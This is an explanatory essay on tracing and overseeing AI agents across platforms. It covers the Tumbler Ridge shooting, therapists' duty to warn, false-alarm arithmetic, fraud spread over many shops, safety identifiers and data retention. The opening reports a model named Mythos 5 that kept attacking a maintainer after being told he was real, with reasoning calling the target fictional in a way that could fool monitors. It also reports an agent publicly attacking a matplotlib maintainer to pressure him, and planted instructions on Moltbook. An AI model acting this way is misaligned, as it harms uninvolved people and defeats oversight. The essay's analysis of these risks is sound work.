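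The researchers then replayed the attack without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, although when asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

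A reviewer who checks a complaint against a provider's records may close the case after reading in the model's reasoning that the target is fictional. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded after an earlier incident that its own monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for that reason. A message from the maintainer saying "I am real and I have nothing to do with this" would have been better evidence than anything in the log.

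Some agents have no institution behind them that will accept responsibility. Anthropic also describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into changing their mind.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

Sometimes a platform learns of a possible danger before anyone is hurt. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. After human review, OpenAI banned the user but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026, that user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. According to DW, the attacker killed their mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, before dying by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged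 Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that staff had disagreed about whether to contact the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to call the police, and company leaders decided against it.

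OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, since an attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, and the weakness was probably in the rule itself. The ban may also have made the danger harder to see, because the user opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police named the suspect. Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

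Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who evade bans, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and to change its referral threshold so that a similar case would now meet it, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. OpenAI could change these company policies again.

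British Columbia wants AI companies to have legal duties. On 21 September 2026, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Four days later, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general had asked the federal government to amend the criminal law to hold AI companies accountable. Parliament would have to pass any such amendment.

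US law lets a communications provider tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities if they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as such a host is unsettled.

### The therapist's duty to protect

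The lawsuit rests on an alleged duty to warn the police, which no court has applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The nearest precedent concerns therapists. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked campus police to detain the patient, but they soon released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and the patient killed her about two months later.

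In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The psychologist in the case had told the police, but the court still allowed the victim's family to pursue its claim.

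Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The same court rejected the claim against the county because it saw no duty to warn a whole neighbourhood. A 1985 California statute limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI could rely on this history if the Tumbler Ridge chats named no target.

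The comparison with therapists is also limited because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a platform may know only an email address and a series of messages, which could be fiction. But OpenAI did more than carry messages, since people reviewed this account and judged it dangerous enough to ban. A court could base a duty on what those reviewers knew without requiring platforms to read everyone's conversations. However, a platform could then reduce its liability by reviewing less.

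### False alarms

Routine reporting would send police to many people who were not planning an attack. Suppose a platform has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 99 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Human reviewers must then decide whom to report.

| Reviewers' threshold | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
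|---|---|---|---|
| High (keeps 90% of real cases and 1% of false ones) | 89 | 1,000 | About 8% |
| Low (keeps 97% of real cases and 10% of false ones) | 96 | 10,000 | About 1% |

In these invented figures, moving from the high threshold to the low one finds seven more attackers and sends police to 9,000 more people. Some people would accept that to save eight lives in one town. Whether the lower threshold is better depends heavily on what the police do with a report. Quietly checking whether someone owns a gun does little harm to an innocent person, but sending armed officers to a suicidal teenager's door could cause a death. According to Edelson, OpenAI argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

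People who expect to be reported may also stop talking. Someone who describes violent thoughts to a chatbot may be writing a novel or looking for help. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients hid their thoughts or therapists avoided treating them. This is one study, and many other factors affect homicide rates, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

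Governments also differ in what they call a threat. A company that reports "extremism" on request would help the police catch attackers in one country and protesters in another. One possible limit comes from US law on child abuse images, which requires providers to report the images they find but not to look for them. This is partly because courts might treat a compulsory search as a government search, which would normally need a warrant.

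The case is stronger for a narrow duty, one that applies when someone states a serious intention to hurt people and a human reviewer has read the statement and believed it. The threat shouldn't have to be imminent, since that condition would have excluded Tumbler Ridge. Platforms could also publish how many people they refer and how many referrals turn out to be mistaken, which nobody outside the companies can count today.

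### Four routes to an answer

After harm, a victim can learn who was responsible in four main ways.

| Route | Who decides | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the platform | The platform | Cheap and quick | A stalker can pose as a victim |
| Court order | A judge | Tests the evidence | Slow, costly, and the victim must know which company to approach |
| Trusted third party | Police, an abuse team or another approved body | Can investigate without showing the victim private data | May serve its own interests |
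| Platform's own choice | The platform | Can come before the victim knows of any harm | The platform may be judging its own mistake |

British Columbia first asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat history, and OpenAI refused, the province's attorney general told reporters (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Privacy law may give a platform good reason to refuse such a request, and a platform that released conversations to anyone who gave a sympathetic reason would soon give some to abusers. But the refusal also denied the province the records that could show whether OpenAI had made a mistake.

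Courts already have ways to decide when a company must identify an anonymous user. In England, a judge can order a company that has become mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, to name the wrongdoer. In the US, victims can sue an unknown "John Doe" and demand the account details from a provider. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous user and to show evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs that evidence against the user's right to speak anonymously. These procedures suit a harassed stranger better than a software maintainer, who may not have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

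A third party can check records that the victim shouldn't see. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts of the July incident.

The routes can also work in sequence. A tracing search through an approved body could tell the maintainer which company to approach, and the company could stop the agent the same day without naming anyone. A judge could decide later whether the maintainer should learn the name. The name can be disclosed then only if the records still exist, so a victim should first ask the company to preserve them. This request reveals nothing about the user, unlike a request to see the logs, and a company has little reason to refuse it.

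## Oversight when each party sees only a part

Tracing an agent starts when a victim notices something. If the agent spreads its misconduct thinly enough, perhaps no victim will notice, because each one sees only a single piece that looks harmless.

This has already happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for any agent reading the site. Sixty were duplicate posts from one actor. The owner of an agent that followed one of these instructions might see only an odd request to a website, while Moltbook could see all sixty posts.

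### Two hundred attempts at 10,000 shops

Suppose a thief has one account on an AI platform and 200 stolen card numbers. The thief uses the assistant to try each card once, each time at a shop picked at random from 10,000. A shop reacts only when three failed payments come from the same source.

A shop reacts only if three attempts land there. For any three of the attempts, the chance that the second and third reach the same shop as the first is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three attempts from 200, so the chance that any shop reacts is about

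1,313,400 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 1.3%.

In a typical run of 200 attempts, about 196 shops get one attempt and two shops get two. The thief would need about 760 attempts to have an even chance of triggering an alert at even one shop. The platform sees all 200 attempts come from one account and could block the account after the third. The card network also sees every payment, but each card appears only once, so the charges may seem to come from 200 unrelated cardholders.

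Even the 1.3% figure depends on the shop being able to recognise the source. When orders come from the platform's servers, a shop that counts failures by IP address would react to the third failed payment across all the platform's users. It would then have to block honest buyers or switch the rule off.

If the platform attaches a code to each order that stays the same for one account at every shop, that fixes the IP address problem. Each shop still sees only one attempt, though, so the chance stays at 1.3%. The code becomes useful when shops report the codes from failed payments to a shared scheme, which reacts once it has three reports of the same code.

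| Shops in the scheme | Attempts the scheme expects to see | Chance that it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| None, each shop on its own | Not applicable | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 32% |
| 200 | 4 | 76% |
| 500 | 10 | 99.8% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 100% |

If every shop takes part, the scheme catches the thief after three attempts. If only 5% take part, it still almost certainly catches the thief, but after about 60 attempts on average.

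The scheme has to count failed payments rather than visits, because an honest buyer's agent may query fifty shops for one coffee machine. If each buyer's code were permanent, shops could also piece together an honest buyer's purchases. The platform could change the code every week. A weekly code would still link 200 attempts made in a few days, but it would be much less useful for building a profile.

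A thief with 100 accounts could make two attempts from each, and no code would reach three attempts. The platform might still notice that the accounts share a device. But if the thief split the 200 attempts evenly among four platforms, each platform would see only 50 of them.

Measurements from computer security suggest that such partial views are common. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading companies that sell lists of the internet addresses and files hackers use. For the 22 hacking groups that both companies tracked, the lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average, so a bank that bought one list would have missed nearly everything on the other.

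### When everyone relies on the platform's verdict

Since the platform sees the most, shops could drop their own checks and follow its decisions. That would stop the thief with 200 cards, but the platform's mistakes would then affect every shop at once.

Suppose each of five shops wrongly refuses 1% of honest buyers, for unrelated reasons. A refused buyer can try the next shop, and the chance that all five refuse a given honest buyer is one in ten billion. If all five follow one verdict with the same error rate, 1% of honest buyers can't buy from any of them.

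Thieves also gain when shops rely on the platform's check instead of running their own. If the platform misses 20% of thieves and a shop's own check misses half, the two together miss 10%, provided their errors are unrelated. A shop that drops its check therefore lets twice as many thieves through. A thief who finds a way past the platform can also use the same method at every shop that relies on it.

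Platforms get some of these judgements wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals, which it judged itself, and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals, but it isn't the error rate for all bans, because most banned users didn't appeal.

Reid and colleagues warn of "model monoculture", in which companies that build on the same few commercial models acquire the same blind spots. If a shop's fraud software runs on the same model as the buyer's assistant, the same trick might work on both, and neither company would necessarily know that they shared a supplier.

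The platform's own agent may also misbehave. A score that describes the user doesn't help here, because the user may be honest. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automated system that reviews the reasoning and actions of agents running on OpenAI's models, for example when they transfer sensitive data, and can stop the conversation. But the review runs alongside the work, so the damage may already be done. The alert goes to the app's developer, not to the shop or stranger on the receiving end. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that its alerts don't form a complete audit history.

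A company that monitors its own agents also has reasons to interpret ambiguous evidence charitably. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Hugging Face contained that attack using its own observations, without waiting for OpenAI to identify the source.

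### What merchants and banks can check

Merchants and banks learn things that the platform doesn't, such as whether the cardholder disputed the charge, whether the parcel came back, and how often an agent visited the site. They can use this to check the platform, but only if they can connect what they see to what the platform told them.

To check a platform's risk scores, shops, processors and banks need to know, at a minimum, that an order came through an agent and which platform sent it. They also need an order reference that they and the platform all keep, so that a bank can match a chargeback in March with a risk score from January. Some of their evidence has to come from outside the platform, such as the customer's earlier orders or the issuer's own identity check, or they would only be comparing the platform's score with itself. They also need a reporting channel that the platform doesn't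 run.

Suppose a processor handles 100,000 orders that a platform rated equally safe, half paid with the platform's own wallet and half with a rival's. If 500 of the orders paid with the platform's wallet turn out fraudulent and 250 of the rival's do, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the platform has rated its own wallet's orders too favorably. A small shop would have too few orders to notice the gap.

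Other kinds of misconduct don't show up in chargebacks. If an assistant steered buyers towards shops that paid a higher commission, the buyers would still get working coffee machines and nobody would dispute a charge. Each favoured shop would see only its own sales, and the other shops would see nothing. To detect the steering, someone would have to examine the options the assistant passed over, and only the platform has those records.

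### The app and the model behind it

The company that runs an assistant often doesn't own the model. Suppose a small travel firm builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model. The firm knows its customers' names and payments. OpenAI receives the requests under the firm's account and may not know which customer sent each one. If a thief spreads 200 attempts evenly over 50 such apps, each firm sees only four. OpenAI receives all 200, but under 50 business accounts.

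Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between the companies that provide models, those that build systems and those that deploy them. They call the result a "many hands problem" and doubt that the EU AI Act's disclosure duties for providers will solve it.

Developers can narrow this gap by sending OpenAI a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that stays the same for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending one but doesn't require it. It tells developers to hash the username or email address, and to send a session code for people who aren't logged in. The identifier lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole app. Without identifiers, an app that keeps sending dangerous requests to GPT-5 can lose access, usually after seven days.

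Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves the choice to the developer and asks for hashed codes. Some developers reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that can forward the same code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on which company's model handles the request. If those companies compared records, they could recognise a person who had moved from one to another.

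Hashing protects people less than it seems to. If two apps hash the same address in the same way, they produce the same code, so the model provider could recognise the same person in both. This would let the provider catch a thief who uses 50 apps, but also follow honest people between a travel app and a therapy app. If each app adds its own secret salt before hashing, the provider can't match people across apps this way. Each developer therefore decides, perhaps without realising it, how much the provider can link.

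The identifiers do little against card fraud at present. OpenAI says it may restrict users over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and relies on the developer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. It also says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a user blocked by mistake would stay blocked in the developer's app.

### What the model provider may keep

A provider can only connect requests that it still has. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer to meet legal duties or protect others from harm. Anthropic's standard limit for its developer interface is also 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?* If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic can keep the conversation for up to two years and the score the software gave it for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore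 still have the score five years after deleting the conversation needed to check it.

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their conversations. These customers must ensure that their users follow OpenAI's policies, which leaves OpenAI responsible for less. OpenAI's safety software had to judge each request alone, like a shop that sees one attempt out of 200.

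Anthropic decided that this was too dangerous for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of retention on every platform that offered them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made customers agree to share data with the model provider before they could use Claude Fable 5. Customers in banking, health care and law objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted internal use.

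Both companies then proposed to run the checks without holding the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the type of activity and its severity. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs are also stored in the customer's cloud account, and the customer's staff review the flags.

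These designs would work well when a thief has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank wants to know. They would work less well when the customer is dishonest, since the first person to hear of the misconduct could be the one responsible. If each customer's records stay in a separate store, then to link one person's activity at two customers, the provider needs some signal that leaves both stores, such as a common identifier. A platform and a group of merchants could use a similar design, in which software searches each merchant's records and reports only matches.

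### Four ways to pool information

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, sort agent systems by the rules their participants share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, as banks and merchants do with a card network. In "open environments", nobody is in charge, as when an unknown agent copies a small website. A company can misjudge which category it is in. For example, a shop that builds a chatbot for human customers may think it controls the whole system, but a customer can send their own agent to talk to the chatbot.

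When agents work across organisations, each company's logs, identity records and monitoring stop at its own boundary unless someone connects them. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity" and trace three gaps to it: nobody can follow an action back to its source, monitor the whole population of agents, or test the combined system. They suggest joint test exercises in a shared environment, and automatic slowdowns when total activity passes a limit. Agents shouldn't know the limit, or they could stay just below it.

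The framework gathers existing research and doesn't measure how well its remedies work. It also excludes people who break the agreed rules, so it applies better to an honest user's faulty agent than to a card thief. But its distinction between levels of shared rules helps in comparing ways to pool information.

Card networks already see payments at every shop, so they could compare fraud rates between platforms. However, their members have to accept their judgements. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that payment firms have dropped. Merchants stay on it for five years, during which they may struggle to find anyone to process their payments.

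In the UK, members of the non-profit Cifas filed more than 421,000 fraud cases in a shared database in 2024. Cifas tells members not to refuse someone solely because the database has a fraud marker against them. Even so, people with markers have lost bank accounts, and the Financial Ombudsman Service has ordered banks to remove unfair markers. Singapore's central bank runs a narrower scheme called COSMIC, through which six large banks have exchanged information about suspicious customers since 2024. A bank may share a customer's details only if the customer's behaviour shows certain warning signs, so most honest customers' details are not shared.

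Voluntary reporting can also decline, because a company benefits from others' reports whether or not it sends its own. The US government runs a service through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped over security concerns. If the scheme in the 200-card example shrank by the same proportion, from 500 shops to 35, its chance of catching the thief would drop from 99.8% to about 3%.

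In a bilateral exchange, two organizations can share information quickly when they know whom to call, as AISI and GitHub did after the July incident. But five platforms would need 50,000 separate agreements to cover 10,000 shops, so small shops would mostly go without. A shop that reports only to the platform also can't do much if the platform ignores its report.

**Access for regulators or auditors.** An auditor with the platform's records could check whether an assistant steers buyers towards purchases with higher commissions, or whether its scores favour its own wallet. Merchants couldn't detect the steering even by pooling their reports. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who monitor only intermittently can't oversee agents properly or step in when necessary. An annual audit, for example, would find the 200 attempts months too late.

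| Arrangement | The 200 attempts | A faulty or biased platform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central network | Sees every payment, but may not see that one account made them | Can compare fraud rates between platforms | Covers only payments |
| Shared reporting body | Catches them if about 5% of shops report and the platform sends a common code | Collects evidence that the platform doesn't control | One false report can follow a person everywhere |
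| Bilateral exchange | Tells the platform which payments failed | Little help if the platform is the problem | Leaves out small shops |
| Regulator or auditor | Finds them too late | Can test verdicts and steering against the records | Slow, and exposes private records |

A shared body and an auditor would best cover each other's weaknesses. The body could spot misconduct within hours if platforms had to send codes and members had to investigate before refusing anyone. The auditor could look for what merchants never see. The thresholds matter because a body that collected every visit would have more information about people's shopping than any single merchant has.

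Blycha and colleagues propose another kind of shared body, an independent legal register that ties each AI agent to an identified person or organisation. They point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Victims could use the register to find out whom to contact, although it wouldn't record what the agent had done. The proposal is untested, and they list participants outside the scheme as one of its limits.

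People in open environments would gain the least from this. A website owner or a harassed stranger could send reports to a shared body, but that body needs a way to link them. Reid and colleagues note that a record of an agent's past conduct works only if the agent's identity persists, because otherwise the agent can return under a new name. An agent that runs in its user's own browser and presents itself as an ordinary visitor gives the website no code to report.
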